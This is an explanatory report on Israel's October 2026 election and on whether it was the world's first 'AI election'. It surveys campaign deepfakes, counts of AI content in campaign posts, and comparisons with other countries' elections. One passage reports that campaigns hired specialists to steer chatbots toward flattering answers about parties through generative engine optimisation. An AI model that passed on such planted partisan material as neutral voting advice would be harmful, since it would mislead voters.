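# Israel's October 2026 election and the claim that it was the world's first "AI election"

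## What was Israel voting on, and who were the main actors?

Israel elected a new parliament, the Knesset, on 27 October 2026. It was the country's first general election since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the first since AI chatbots and convincing AI-made video came into everyday use. That morning Siobhan Kennedy of Britain's Channel 4 News reported that people were calling the vote the world's first "AI election", and asked whether AI would influence how Israelis voted. Much of what the prime minister's side made with AI was about a much older political dispute over whether a government that depends on Arab parties is legitimate.

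Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister and leader of the right-wing Likud party, was the main issue. *The start of the election campaign in Israel* (2026), an August analysis from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, described the vote as a referendum on his policies, especially his response to the war. The opposition held the government responsible for the failures of 7 October, while Netanyahu blamed the army and the intelligence services.

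The other big dispute was over the draft. Ultra-Orthodox men who study in religious seminaries had avoided military service for decades, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled their exemptions unconstitutional, which made about 100,000 students liable to be drafted. *Israel's 2026 elections* (Paz and van Veen, 2026) coded 188 public statements that leading politicians made between April and June. The draft was the most common theme, with 55 statements, followed by the occupation and annexation of Palestinian territory with 43, the war with Hezbollah with 36 and the war with Iran with 35. The paper's six themes were chosen in advance, so the count compares only those themes and leaves out anything else the politicians talked about.

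### How a Knesset election works

Israelis vote for a party rather than individual candidates. The whole country is a single constituency, and each party submits a ranked list of candidates before the election. The 120 seats are divided roughly in proportion to the votes, but a party needs at least 3.25% of the valid votes to win any, which in 2026 meant 184,947 votes. A party that falls just short gets no seats instead of about four.

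This means a small shift in votes can have a large effect on seats. In the previous election, in November 2022, the left-wing party Meretz missed the threshold by roughly 4,000 votes, and Netanyahu's allies won a comfortable majority of seats although the two sides were close in votes.

A majority is 61 seats, and no party has ever won that many alone, so the election determines only which parties bargain with each other to form a government. The president consults the party leaders and then asks one member of the Knesset to form a government. That person has four weeks, with a possible extension of two more, and must then win a confidence vote. The vote requires only more votes for than against, which turned out to be important because a government with fewer than 61 supporters can take office if enough other members abstain.

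### The two blocs and the Arab parties

In Israel, a bloc is a group of parties expected to back the same candidate for prime minister. In October 2026 there were two blocs, one that supported Netanyahu and one that wanted to replace him. Two Arab-led lists belonged to neither. The seat counts below are final.

| Bloc | Party | Who they are | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu's | Likud | Right; Benjamin Netanyahu | 27 |
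| | United Torah Judaism | Ultra-Orthodox | 7 |
| | Otzma Yehudit | Far right; Itamar Ben-Gvir | 7 |
| | Shas | Ultra-Orthodox; Aryeh Deri | 6 |
| | Religious Zionist Party | Far right; Bezalel Smotrich | 6 |
| Opposition | Yashar | Centre-right; Gadi Eisenkot | 21 |
| | Together | Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid | 12 |
| | The Democrats | Left; Yair Golan | 8 |
| | Yisrael Beytenu | Secular; Avigdor Liberman | 7 |
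| Arab-led | Joint List | Alliance of parties | 11 |
| | Ra'am | Conservative; Mansour Abbas | 8 |

Netanyahu is Israel's longest-serving prime minister, and a corruption case against him was still running during the campaign. His majority depended on the far right and on the two ultra-Orthodox parties, whose core demand was to keep the draft exemptions. Smotrich, one of the far right's two main leaders, spent much of the spring celebrating settlement expansion in the West Bank. He broke with the ultra-Orthodox parties on the draft, calling for the immediate conscription of men who were not studying full time.

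Gadi Eisenkot, the main challenger, commanded the army from 2015 to 2019. His son died fighting in Gaza in 2023. His party, Yashar, had no seats in the outgoing Knesset. For most of the spring the leading opposition force was Together (Beyachad in Hebrew), which Bennett and Lapid formed on 26 April by merging their parties. Both men had served as prime minister between 2021 and 2022. Bennett comes from the nationalist-religious right and Lapid from the secular centre, but Paz and van Veen point out that they agreed entirely about conscription. By late June Yashar had overtaken Together in the polls.

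About a fifth of Israel's citizens are Arab. The Joint List is an alliance of Arab-led parties that first ran in 2015, after the Knesset raised the electoral threshold to its present level, putting the smaller parties at risk of losing their seats. Ra'am, a conservative Islamic party, ran separately in 2026. Its leader, Mansour Abbas, made history in 2021 by taking Ra'am into the coalition that removed Netanyahu from office and replaced him with Bennett. That coalition won its confidence vote 60 to 59, so it could not have taken office without Ra'am.

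### Why Arab parties were the main line of attack

Netanyahu's side kept telling voters that the Jewish opposition parties would form a coalition with Arab parties, although the leaders of the Jewish opposition parties had ruled this out. The polls made the charge easy to make. In August, according to PISM, Netanyahu's coalition could expect about 50 seats, and only some polls gave the Jewish opposition parties a bare majority of 61. Without that majority, Eisenkot would need Arab parties to vote for his government or at least abstain.

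Likud put up billboards across the country showing the slogan "The Right or Palestine" beside the faces of Arab politicians, according to The Straits Times' *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026). The party also spread this message in AI-made clips. Thair Abu Ras of the Van Leer Jerusalem Institute called this incitement. In his view, the right regards any coalition with an Arab party as illegitimate and was trying to force that view on Eisenkot's camp too.

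The slogan combined two claims. The first, that Eisenkot could not govern without Arab support, was a forecast and a reasonable reading of the polls. The second was that such support would amount to handing the country to its enemies. The slogan included no argument for this, and the 2021–22 government, which relied on Ra'am, is a fairly direct counterexample. But the attack could work without persuading many people of the second claim, as long as it worried right-wing voters who were tired of Netanyahu and were considering Eisenkot or Bennett.

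Netanyahu had used a blunter version before. On election day in March 2015 he posted a video, an ordinary recording of himself talking to a camera, in which he warned that right-wing rule was in danger because Arab voters were going to the polls "in droves" and left-wing organisations were bringing them in buses. The last polls had put Likud behind, but it won with 30 seats. He apologised to Arab citizens a few days later. It is hard to say how much the video contributed, because he had spent the final stretch of the campaign urging right-wing voters to return to Likud. Israelis remember it as the standard example of an election-day scare about Arab turnout. It is also the background to an image of Arab voters that FakeReporter, an Israeli disinformation watchdog, reported from election day in 2026.

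### Generative AI, and what had changed since 2022

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Its developers train it on enormous collections of existing material until it can produce new examples that follow the same patterns. Many image generators begin with random noise and clean it up step by step until the picture fits the user's written description. The user needs hardly any skill, and making a hundred versions takes little more effort than making one. In ordinary photo editing, someone alters existing photographs, for example by pasting a face from one picture into another and fixing the light, and the result depends on that person's skill and patience. The original pictures usually exist somewhere, so a fact-checker can often find them and show what the editor changed, whereas an AI-generated image may have no original. The two overlap in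 practice, because generative tools can also alter a real photograph or imitate a real person's voice from a short recording.

The term "deepfake" is narrower, covering only realistic synthetic or altered media that a reasonable viewer could take for a record of a real event. A lifelike clip of Eisenkot conceding defeat on the eve of the vote would be a deepfake, but an AI-made clip that shows him as a cartoon puppet isn't. The distinction matters legally because Israel's election rules of July 2026 require a notice on campaign material that contains deepfakes.

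When Israelis voted on 1 November 2022, image generators had been open to the public for only a few months and regularly produced mangled hands and unreadable lettering. OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks after that election. Video generators took longer to become convincing. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which makes short clips with matching speech and sound from a written description. The 2026 campaign was therefore the first in Israel in which anyone with a phone could make a passable video of a politician in an afternoon, and the first in which voters could ask a chatbot about the parties.

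### The result

Early reports had Netanyahu ahead but short of a majority, and the official count confirmed this. Israel National News' *Final election results released* (2026) gives the figures published on 30 October by the Central Elections Committee, which runs Israeli elections: 53 seats for Netanyahu's bloc, 48 for the opposition and 19 for the Arab parties. Likud was the largest party. The Committee still had minor corrections to make before it sent the results to the president on 4 November, but the seat numbers look reliable. Globes' *Count complete* (2026) had reported the same distribution the evening before the Committee published its figures, from a count with about 127,000 fewer votes, and news reports from December still use the figure of 48 opposition seats. The Committee also said that an investigation by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, into suspected manipulation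 of the election would not affect the results.

Netanyahu's loss was heavy, though slightly smaller than the August polls had suggested. His coalition's parties had held 68 seats in the outgoing Knesset, according to IANS's *Israel election results* (2026). Shas had its worst result since 1992. The Arab parties nearly doubled their seats, from 10 to 19.

Turnout was 77.9%, the highest in decades, and the most striking change was among Arab citizens. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Rise in Voter Turnout in Arab Society* puts their turnout at about 77%, up from 53.2% in 2022. In the unrecognised Bedouin villages of the Negev desert, it rose from about 38% to about 74%. These figures come from polling stations in Arab and Druze towns and leave out Arab voters in mixed cities such as Haifa, so they may change slightly. If they are roughly right, turnout in the rest of the electorate, which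 is overwhelmingly Jewish, must have been about 78%, and the wide gap of 2022 had almost closed. The 19 seats were a record, but Arab turnout had been higher in 1996, at 79.3%.

Arik Rudnitzky, who wrote the Institute's analysis, attributes the rise mainly to four years of government policy and racist remarks by members of the government. Al-Monitor's *Arab Israelis proud of high election turnout, uncertain for future* (2026) gives a similar explanation through the example of Maysa Nasser, a librarian from northern Israel who had never thought of voting before but did so because of the racism she felt from the government.

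With Netanyahu's bloc at 53 seats and Eisenkot's at 48, the Arab parties held the balance, as Likud had warned they would. Eisenkot began looking for a way to use their support without bringing them into the government. *Eisenkot weighs minority government with outside backing from Arab and Haredi parties* (Ettinger, 2026) described a plan from the first days after the election to win a confidence vote 49 to 46, with 25 members abstaining. The 46 are Netanyahu's bloc without United Torah Judaism's seven members, who would abstain. Liberman, one of Eisenkot's partners, opposed the arrangement.

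President Isaac Herzog nevertheless gave Eisenkot the first attempt at forming a government on 8 November, two days before the new members took their oaths, according to *Israel's parliament sworn in as Eisenkot tries to forge a government* (Scheer, 2026). The attempt nearly failed in early December over whether a coalition could depend on the main Arab factions, according to *Israel's Eisenkot back on track in bid to oust Netanyahu* (Lubell, 2026). Bennett, whose own government had relied on Ra'am, said that weekend that he would vote against a government that relied on Arab lawmakers. Members of his party defied him and announced that they would join Yashar, which saved six votes for Eisenkot.

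Late on 6 December, shortly before his deadline, Eisenkot told Herzog that he had formed a government, but he gave no details, according to ABC News' *Israeli opposition leader Eisenkot says he's formed new government* (2026). At midday he had controlled only 47 seats, one fewer than on election night, because an ally had defected. The confidence vote would come on 10 December at the earliest, according to i24NEWS's *How can a 47-seat coalition win in a 120-seat Knesset?* (2026). If United Torah Judaism and all 19 Arab members abstained, he would win by 47 to 46. One more vote against him would produce a tie, which is not enough to win. As of 7 December, Netanyahu was still prime minister.

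## Who called it the first "AI election", and was it the first?

Channel 4 News published Kennedy's *Inside the world’s first ‘AI election’* (2026) in its newsletter at 10:00 London time (noon in Israel) on election day, with about ten hours of voting left. Kennedy could therefore describe the campaign up to that point, but not the result or most of what would circulate online that day. By 4 p.m. turnout had reached 55.7%, the highest ever at that hour, according to The Times of Israel's *Turnout hits historic high as Israel votes* (2026).

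She opens with "It's being called the world's first 'AI election'" but does not name anyone who called it that. Reporters often use this wording to repeat a striking phrase without vouching for it, but readers then can't check who made the claim or what they meant. Her evidence is about how much AI there was in Israel's campaign, and she does not compare it with other countries' elections, which she would have to do to support the word "first".

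Some of the evidence came from Netanyahu's feed on X. In one clip, AI versions of Netanyahu and Donald Trump sit side by side laughing uncontrollably, followed by real footage of bombs falling on Iran. Another shows Eisenkot carrying a baby with the face of Mansour Abbas, the leader of Ra'am. Kennedy also cited an Open University count of more than 50,000 posts by politicians and parties, almost 15% of which used AI. In a survey by the Israel Internet Association that she cited, a quarter of Israelis were considering asking AI for help choosing a party. She interviewed Sharon Haleva-Amir, a communications professor who fears that people who can't tell real from fake will end up believing nothing. Ifigenia Moutzi, who researches online disinformation, analysed election posts for her and found that AI content got nearly three times as many likes as other posts.

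Kennedy simplified some of this. She wrote that the posts in the Open University's count contained "deepfakes", but the researchers counted anything that politicians had made "at least in part" with AI, according to Calcalist's *1,097 AI posts and counting*. That definition includes the baby with Abbas's face, which Kennedy herself called obviously fake. She also mentioned only chatbots when describing the survey, which covered AI tools "or another online service", according to Calcalist's *AI Enters the Israeli Election*. Both changes strengthen the case for the "AI election" label by making the campaign look more deceptive, and chatbots more popular, than the data can show. Kennedy also wrote that the Central Elections Committee required labels on all AI-generated posts, but the rule covers only material that people could mistake for authentic, as The Jerusalem Post's *Israel must enforce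 its new election rules* explained.

Kennedy wrote that her team had looked at how prolific deepfakes had become, and linked to Channel 4's *Could deepfakes change the way you vote?* (2024). The six-minute report, about how much damage someone could do to democracy with a laptop and £100, came out that April, two and a half years before Israel's election.

Channel 4 had already tested its own question in an experiment for its *Dispatches* programme, which New Statesman (2024) described. Researchers told a group of undecided British voters that they wanted reactions to news and campaign material. They mixed in deepfakes of the two main party leaders, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, announcing invented policies or confessing to invented plans. The voters then filled in mock ballots, and all but two voted the way the fakes had pushed them. The reported success rate was 92%, which implies a group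 of only about 25 people. In a real campaign, opponents and journalists also have time to contradict a fake, and voters have many other things on their minds. The experiment suggests that a fake can sway people who believe it, but it doesn't show how often this happens in an actual election.

### From "first in Israel" to "first in the world"

Israelis had been making a more modest claim for almost a year. Late in 2025, Jewish Insider's *Experts raise red flags over AI’s potential to disrupt Israel’s next election* reported that this would be the first campaign in which anyone could easily use AI to make images and videos and write text quickly. In context, "first" meant first in Israel, which is about right, since the 2022 election came before ChatGPT.

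The claim that 2026 was Israel's first national election with generative AI needs only small qualifications. Israel held municipal elections in February 2024, when generative AI tools already existed. Some politicians also used these tools outside campaigns. Israel Katz, for example, often posted AI-generated images ridiculing Israel's enemies when he was foreign minister in 2024. Automated campaigning is older than generative AI. In 2019 Netanyahu used a chatbot called the "Bibi-Bot" to talk to voters privately in Facebook Messenger, according to The Seventh Eye, an Israeli site that covers the media. But that was years before chatbots could hold an open-ended conversation.

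The worldwide claim is harder to trace, but it leads back to Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, an expert in law and technology at the Israel Democracy Institute. In her Times of Israel op-ed, *Israel's first AI-era elections will put democracy to the test*, she called the vote "the first Israeli elections held in the age of artificial intelligence". She was worried about the combination of floods of generated content, messages tailored to each person's emotions, and chatbots acting as political advisers. She also warned of the liar's dividend, the advantage a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as an AI fake.

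Her institute, the Israel Democracy Institute, posted a slightly different version, *Israel's First Elections in the Age of AI*, which omits the word "Israeli" from that sentence. The title still makes her meaning clear. But quoted alone, the sentence would be a false claim about the whole world, since dozens of countries had voted since ChatGPT came out.

A version of the worldwide claim appeared a week before Kennedy's article. On 20 October, *باحثة* (2026), an article on the Egyptian news site Vetogate whose title begins with the word "Researcher", credited Shwartz Altshuler with saying that this would be the first election in the world to rely on AI. It credited The Wall Street Journal with a softer claim, that the era of AI elections had begun. Shwartz Altshuler may well have made exactly that worldwide claim to a reporter, but it goes far beyond what she wrote in her op-ed. The words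 "in Israel" could easily have been dropped from "first in Israel" in translation between Hebrew, English and Arabic.

Other outlets gave AI as much prominence without using the word "first". The subheading of Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence is coming for Israel’s voters* (2026), published at the end of September, advised governments and voters elsewhere to watch. DW's *Eleição em Israel vira laboratório político da IA* (2026), from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, described the election as a political laboratory for AI. IsraelValley's *Elections législatives en Israël* (2026), on a French-language site, reported that all the parties were attacking one another with doctored videos. The day before the vote, Einhorn (2026) told readers of the business daily Globes to expect a flood of deepfakes on election day, in *הדיפ־פייק בשיא. איך אפשר להתגונן מפניו?* ("Deepfakes are at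 their peak. How can you protect yourself?").

The ynetnews opinion piece *Israel's first AI prime minister* made an unrelated claim, that Israel would be "the first meaningful western democracy to choose its AI-era prime minister". That claim was about how the winner would have to govern, and it would hold even if no party had used AI in its campaign.

Israelis had good reason to doubt the worldwide claim well before October. In July the Knesset's research centre published a study of AI and elections. Kahan (2026) reported in *הכנסת מזהירה* ("The Knesset warns") that the study described how political campaigns abroad had already relied on voice clones, deepfakes and sophisticated bots, and warned that Israel was not ready for such tactics.

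### Four things "AI election" could mean

Whether Israel was first depends on what makes something an AI election. People use the phrase for at least four different things:

- AI content makes up a large share of what the campaigns publish.
- AI fakes deceive voters about what really happened.
- Voters ask AI which party to choose.
- AI changes who wins.

An election can be one of these without being the others. A party can fill its feed with AI cartoons that fool nobody, while a single convincing recording can mislead thousands of people in a campaign with hardly any other AI. Kennedy's article touches on all four, which is partly why the label sounds plausible. But other countries were ahead of Israel in both the amount of AI content and its use to deceive, and nobody has shown that AI decided Israel's result. Israel is most likely to have been first in the use of chatbots for voting advice,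 although the evidence for that is thin.

### Fakes that voters could believe

The best-known early case is Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be discussing with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said the conversation had never happened. The recording appeared during the pre-election silence period required by Slovak law, which limited the media's ability to debunk it. Šimečka's party finished second to former prime minister Robert Fico's party, Smer.

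A few months later, thousands of voters in the US state of New Hampshire got a phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to skip the primary and save their vote for the general election. Blizovsky (2026), in *לא רק דיפ־פייק* ("Not only deepfakes"), considers this a clear case of using AI to keep people from voting, but he points out that we can't know from the calls alone how many people stayed at home.

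Ireland had a similar scare in its 2025 presidential election, when a widely shared deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, a study by Krekó, Demény and colleagues published by the European Digital Media Observatory, reports that the deepfake caused a lot of confusion, but Connolly won.

Israel's campaign had deceptive material too, and Kennedy wrote that it was hard to tell what was real in many of the posts she saw. But most of the examples she described in detail were obviously artificial. One of the most popular showed Eisenkot as a character in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, stealing votes from right-wing politicians and delivering them to Arab ones. Yuval Dror, a former dean of media studies at an Israeli college, had predicted something similar in Jewish Insider. He thought people would usually recognise AI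 video, and that it would mainly save campaigns the cost of actors and advertising agencies. He was more worried about AI-written text, which is harder to detect and can make a handful of people look like a mass movement. Even if Dror underestimated the effect of the videos, Slovakia's election had taken place three years before Israel's.

### Campaigns full of AI content

Journalists were already asking about a first AI election in November 2023, when The New York Times ran an article headlined "Is Argentina the First A.I. Election?" Supporters or staff of both candidates in Argentina's presidential runoff, Sergio Massa and the eventual winner, Javier Milei, produced many AI images. Massa's side made heroic posters of him in the style of old propaganda art, and Milei shared a picture of Massa as a communist leader. Much of this material was plainly invented, like the Israeli clips of Eisenkot.

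In India's 2024 general election, parties used AI largely with the consent of the people it imitated. Candidates made calls in which a clone of their own voice greeted voters by name, and software translated speeches by Narendra Modi, the prime minister, into other Indian languages. In the southern state of Tamil Nadu, a party used AI to show its late leader, Muthuvel Karunanidhi, praising his successors. Deceptive fakes also circulated, including videos of Bollywood actors who appeared to criticise Modi. More than 600 million people voted, so India has a strong rival claim to Israel's for any title based on how many people AI campaigning might have reached.

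Hungary is the closest parallel, and it voted only six months before Israel. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, faced a serious challenge from Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Krekó and colleagues write that Fidesz exploited AI disinformation "to a degree that no other EU country has yet experienced". Its videos and images showed the horrors of war, which Fidesz said a Tisza government would bring closer, and portrayed Magyar as a puppet of the Ukrainian president and the head of the European Commission. Netanyahu's side similarly portrayed Eisenkot as a puppet of Arab politicians.

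Pro-government media in the Hungarian campaign even circulated a forged, AI-written "Tisza programme" full of absurd promises, such as extra taxes on pets. Every household received a tabloid about these promises, even though a court had ruled against it. Social media platforms had banned political advertising, but their filters didn't always detect it. When a platform removed an advert, the advertisers immediately reposted it, and it sometimes stayed up for several hours before being removed again.

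The study includes a telephone survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults from late March 2026, a few weeks before the vote. 73% of respondents had come across AI-generated content on social media. Of those who had seen deepfake videos, 52% had been unsure whether a video was real. 37% of all respondents said that manipulated content had fooled them at some point, but this figure could easily be too low, because people who never found out they were fooled can't report it.

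It is hard to tell whether Israel's campaign contained more AI than Hungary's, because the Hungarian researchers asked people what they had seen, while the Open University counted what politicians posted. Kennedy reports from that count that just under a third of Likud's posts used AI. That share is high, but there is no matching figure for Fidesz, and a party that uses AI in a smaller share of its posts can still reach more people with it. Israel's campaign may appear to have contained more AI only because it was measured better.

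The US midterm elections took place on 3 November, a week after Israel's vote, but American campaigns had already been using AI for months. Blizovsky cites the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising and by early September had identified at least 164 political adverts made or improved with AI. Campaigns had spent almost $80 million on them, and 69% carried no notice of the AI use. The researchers thought this was an undercount. Blizovsky notes that the total can include adverts in which AI only improved a picture or drew a background, so it isn't a count of deepfakes. Campaigns in both countries were using AI heavily at the same time, so voting a week earlier doesn't make Israel's election the first in any useful sense.

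### Results that AI may have changed

Evidence that AI changed voters' behavior would be the strongest reason to call something an AI election, and it is the hardest to establish. Blizovsky separates four levels of evidence: the technology can do something, someone has used it, someone has spread the result in a coordinated way, and it has changed how people behaved at the polls. He argues that most of the cases in the news only reach one of the first three. High view counts don't establish the fourth, because people can watch a video without changing their vote.

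Slovakia is where people most often claim that a deepfake changed an election result. Krekó and colleagues write more cautiously that audio deepfakes "might have had an impact" in moving voters to Smer. The recording's timing and content make this possible, but Smer's supporters also had ordinary reasons to vote for it, and no one can know how the election would have gone without the recording.

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, had unexpectedly won. The court's reasons included the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, as well as undeclared campaign funding. The intelligence documents that the government had published were mostly about coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, neither of which requires AI. Still, Romania's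 would be the first AI election if the test were whether a court cited AI among its reasons for annulling a vote.

In Hungary, by contrast, Fidesz ran one of the most AI-heavy campaigns on record and lost. Krekó and colleagues think one reason was a backlash, since 90% of people in their survey found the use of AI-generated or manipulated content in politics entirely unacceptable. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can disapprove of a method and still absorb its message. The researchers also give other explanations that seem at least as important. Voters trusted Magyar more than Orbán, and Magyar ran a hopeful campaign about health care, education and corruption while Fidesz kept talking about Ukraine. Independent online media had also built up a large audience, and advance warnings had prepared people for some of the manipulation.

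Netanyahu's bloc also lost its majority in October, so in two elections that year, the side best known for AI campaigning did badly. This doesn't show that AI content is ineffective, because a party already in trouble has more reason to try something new, and it might have lost by more without it. But if AI decided Israel's election, it didn't do so by helping its heaviest user win, as most of the warnings had described.

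### Voters who asked AI for advice

In most of the earlier elections, chatbots were either very new or played a minor part. ChatGPT was less than a year old when Slovaks voted in 2023. By the autumn of 2025, 85% of Israelis had used it and 76% used it frequently, according to an Israel Internet Association study cited by Jewish Insider. Shwartz Altshuler told the site that people would ask chatbots whether to vote and for whom, and that "we have not seen anything like this before". Unlike large numbers of cartoons or a forged recording, voters asking chatbots for advice was a new way for AI to enter a national campaign, and Israelis had taken up the technology unusually quickly.

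Some campaigns hired specialists to steer chatbots towards flattering answers about particular parties and politicians, according to Vetogate, citing The Wall Street Journal. The method, called generative engine optimisation, usually means publishing material online in a form that chatbots are likely to pick up and repeat. It is the successor to the older practice of getting a website to the top of Google's results.

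But American midterm candidates were doing the same thing in the same weeks, as The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* described. Reuters had seen a proposal to influence how AI systems describe Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION CAMPAIGNS*. American campaigns were targeting systems including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

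Israel voted a week before the United States, so it could have been the first country where a substantial minority of voters took advice from a chatbot. The Internet Association's survey can't show whether it was, because it counted people who were only considering taking such advice, and some of them may have had another online service in mind. Comparable figures from the countries that voted earlier in 2026 would also be needed. Hungary is the obvious place to look, but Krekó and colleagues report only what Hungarians thought of AI videos and images, not how many asked a chatbot about Orbán or Magyar.

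## How much of the parties' output was made with AI?

The figures Kennedy cited for politicians' posts come from "This is AI" (*Ze be-AI* in Hebrew), a research project led by Anat Ben-David of the Open University of Israel. By election day, it had found AI in about one in seven posts by parties and politicians, and in nearly one in three of Likud's. But the project counted any use of AI, including a single graphic in an otherwise ordinary video, so these numbers measure how common the tools were and are little help in estimating how many voters the posts misled.

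The project started counting on 28 July, two days after Israel's rules on marking deepfakes took effect. It followed the accounts of parties and politicians on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok. It recorded every item in which it found AI in a public database, with the platform, type of content and date. The Russian-language news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) reported in *Создан сервис для отслеживания использования ИИ в предвыборной агитации* ("A service for tracking the use of AI in election campaigning") that the project's site was available in Hebrew, English and Arabic.

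The Shamgar Center for Digital Law and Innovation and the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, both at Tel Aviv University, paid for the work. Bright Data, an Israeli company, supplied the tools that collected the posts. The two centres also run a research forum on elections and AI. The Safra Center's *Elections, Digital Platforms, and Artificial Intelligence* describes the forum's backdrop as Israel's "ongoing democratic crisis". A Likud supporter might take that phrase as a sign of political bias among the funders, which matters because the project's main finding is that Likud used far more AI than anyone else. Ben-David's answer was "We are not selective about what we upload. We look at everyone." The database is public, so a sceptic can at least check whether the Likud items belong there.

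### How the project identified AI

Calcalist described the procedure in August. The researchers went through these steps in order:

1. They checked whether the account's owner had posted a notice saying that the content used AI.
2. They checked whether the platform had labelled it as AI-generated.
3. They looked for a watermark, a mark that some AI systems leave in whatever they produce.
4. If they found none of these, they ran the content through AI-detection software.
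5. A human team reviewed the software's findings and had to approve them.

The first three steps give fairly solid evidence, since a politician has little reason to claim falsely that a video is AI-made. The fourth gives much weaker evidence, because detection software can only estimate how likely it is that a picture or video was made with AI. The project could therefore identify AI more reliably for a party that labelled its material than for one that didn't.

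### The August figures

By mid-August, apparently Sunday the 16th, the project had collected 8,611 posts and found AI in 1,097 of them, or 12.7%. Videos made up 76% of the AI posts and images the rest. Facebook had 32% of the AI posts, Instagram 30%, X 20% and TikTok 18%. The project counted posts, so a clip that a politician posted on all four platforms probably counted four times.

AI use was rising quickly. On 28 July politicians published nine AI items, 3.4% of that day's posts. On the Friday before Calcalist's report they published 138, or 19.8%, the highest share up to then. These percentages imply that total posts rose from about 265 to about 700 a day, so AI items increased about fifteenfold while total posts less than tripled. This comparison somewhat overstates the trend because it uses the first day of the count and the busiest day for AI.

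Likud accounted for most of the AI content:

| Party | AI items, 28 July to mid-August | Share of all AI items |
|---|---|---|
| Likud | 773 | 70% |
| The Democrats | 56 | 5% |
| Yisrael Beytenu | 55 | 5% |
| Yashar | 38 | 3% |
| Together (listed as Beyachad-Yesh Atid) | 30 | 3% |
| Otzma Yehudit | 30 | 3% |
| All others | 115 | 10% |

Four people published half of Likud's AI items and more than a third of all parties' AI items. Ariel Kallner, a Likud politician, published 179, the same number as the Democrats, Yisrael Beytenu, Yashar and Together combined. Hanoch Milwidsky published 79, Dudi Amsalem 66 and Avihai Boaron 61.

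One reason was Likud's primaries, in which party members choose and rank the candidates on the party's list. Voters in the general election can't change that order, so the primaries can decide whether a Likud politician has a realistic chance of a seat. Candidates compete against their own colleagues on limited budgets, and AI video suits them because it costs almost nothing and gets attention. Much of the AI content in the August figures may therefore have been aimed at Likud members choosing between Kallner and Amsalem, rather than at general-election voters deciding between Likud and Yashar.

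### A party's share of AI content and its own rate of use

The 70% figure is the share of AI items that came from Likud. According to Kennedy, just under a third of Likud's own posts used AI by election day, which was still the highest share of any party.

The first percentage depends on how much a party posts as well as how often it uses AI. Likud had 32 members in the outgoing Knesset, more than any other party, and its primary candidates had good reason to post often. It would have had a large share of the AI content even if it had used AI no more often than other parties. If, for illustration, Likud was already using AI in a third of its posts in August, its 773 items would imply about 2,300 posts, roughly 27% of everything the project had collected, and the other parties would have used AI in about 5% of theirs. Likud's share of the AI content would then reflect both heavy posting and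 a rate of AI use over six times that of the other parties.

Calcalist gave a figure of 16% for two Likud politicians, Kallner and Netanyahu, but the two figures measure different things. Kallner's 179 AI items were 16% of all the AI content in the database. Netanyahu's 20 AI items were less than 2% of that content but 16% of his own posts, which implies that he had posted about 125 times since 28 July.

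In August, Netanyahu used AI only slightly more often than the average politician in the database, but by election day AI appeared in more than a quarter of his posts. A separate check by the news site ynet, *המטרה - השחרה* (2026) ("The aim is to smear"), also ranked him first among 13 party leaders for how often his posts were classified as AI. Its journalists had the AI model Claude classify the leaders' posts on the same four platforms between 16 September and 17 October. General-purpose chatbots don't reliably detect AI-made content, so this is weak evidence of exactly how much AI he used, but it supports the ranking because the method differs from the database's.

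### From August to election day

On 19 August, about three days after Calcalist's figures, NEWSru.co.il reported that the database had grown to 10,928 posts, of which 1,507 (13.8%) contained AI. Almost 18% of the posts added between the two counts therefore contained AI. The site also attributed 882 AI items to Likud, or 71% of the total by its account, but 882 is only 59% of 1,507. The most likely explanation is that the Likud figures came from a slightly earlier count. NEWSru.co.il was partly relaying a report by Israel's Channel 12, and 882 is 71% of about 1,240, a total of AI posts that the database must have passed between the two dates.

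From the end of August, the business daily Globes published the project's findings in a weekly column that Yuval Einhorn wrote with the project. Globes announced the arrangement in *ליברמן ואיזנקוט רוכבים על סוס?* (2026) ("Liberman and Eisenkot riding a horse?"), named after an image of the two opposition leaders on a Trojan horse.

In the first one, on 31 August, Einhorn reported that Likud and Yashar had used AI the most that week. This was a sharp change for Yashar, which had published only 38 AI items in the whole period up to mid-August. By Einhorn's 7 September column, Yashar was using less AI, Likud still led, and small parties were using more. At the end of September, Einhorn described the small parties as storming into AI, under a headline that called it the answer to the electoral threshold. Like the Likud primary candidates, these parties had little money and a serious risk of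 ending up with no seats.

Politicians kept using AI through the autumn holidays, usually a quiet time in Israeli politics, according to Einhorn's column of 5 October. A week later, in *לאן המפלגות מכוונות את הקמפיינים ב־AI?* ("Where are the parties aiming their AI campaigns?"), Einhorn (2026) reported that the parties were aiming their AI content at platforms other than TikTok, the obvious one for reaching young people. TikTok had come last in August too.

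Kennedy's election-day figures, almost 15% of more than 50,000 posts, come to roughly 7,500 posts with AI. Subtracting the August numbers leaves about 39,000 posts published after 19 August, of which about 15% used AI. The steep rise of early August had therefore levelled off, and the one-day figure of 19.8% was well above what became normal. AI use didn't fall after the primaries, which NEWSru.co.il was already referring to as past on 19 August. Over the following ten weeks, politicians used AI slightly more often than they had before. The primaries help to explain why Likud was so far ahead in August, but not the overall level of AI use in the campaign.

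Likud's share of all AI content probably fell from 70% as other parties caught up, but it is unclear by how much. In a 2 November look back on the series, *בחירות ה־AI הראשונות הסתיימו. מה למדנו מהן?* ("The first AI election is over. What did we learn from it?"), Einhorn (2026) noted that the parties that published the most didn't always get the most attention.

### Posts that mix real and AI material

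One of Netanyahu's 20 items in August was an Instagram video with excerpts from an interview with a man from Gaza, which the pro-government Channel 14 had broadcast. The man and his words were real, but some of the threatening graphics shown with them were made with AI. The project counts this video as one AI item in its database, the same as a video made entirely with AI.

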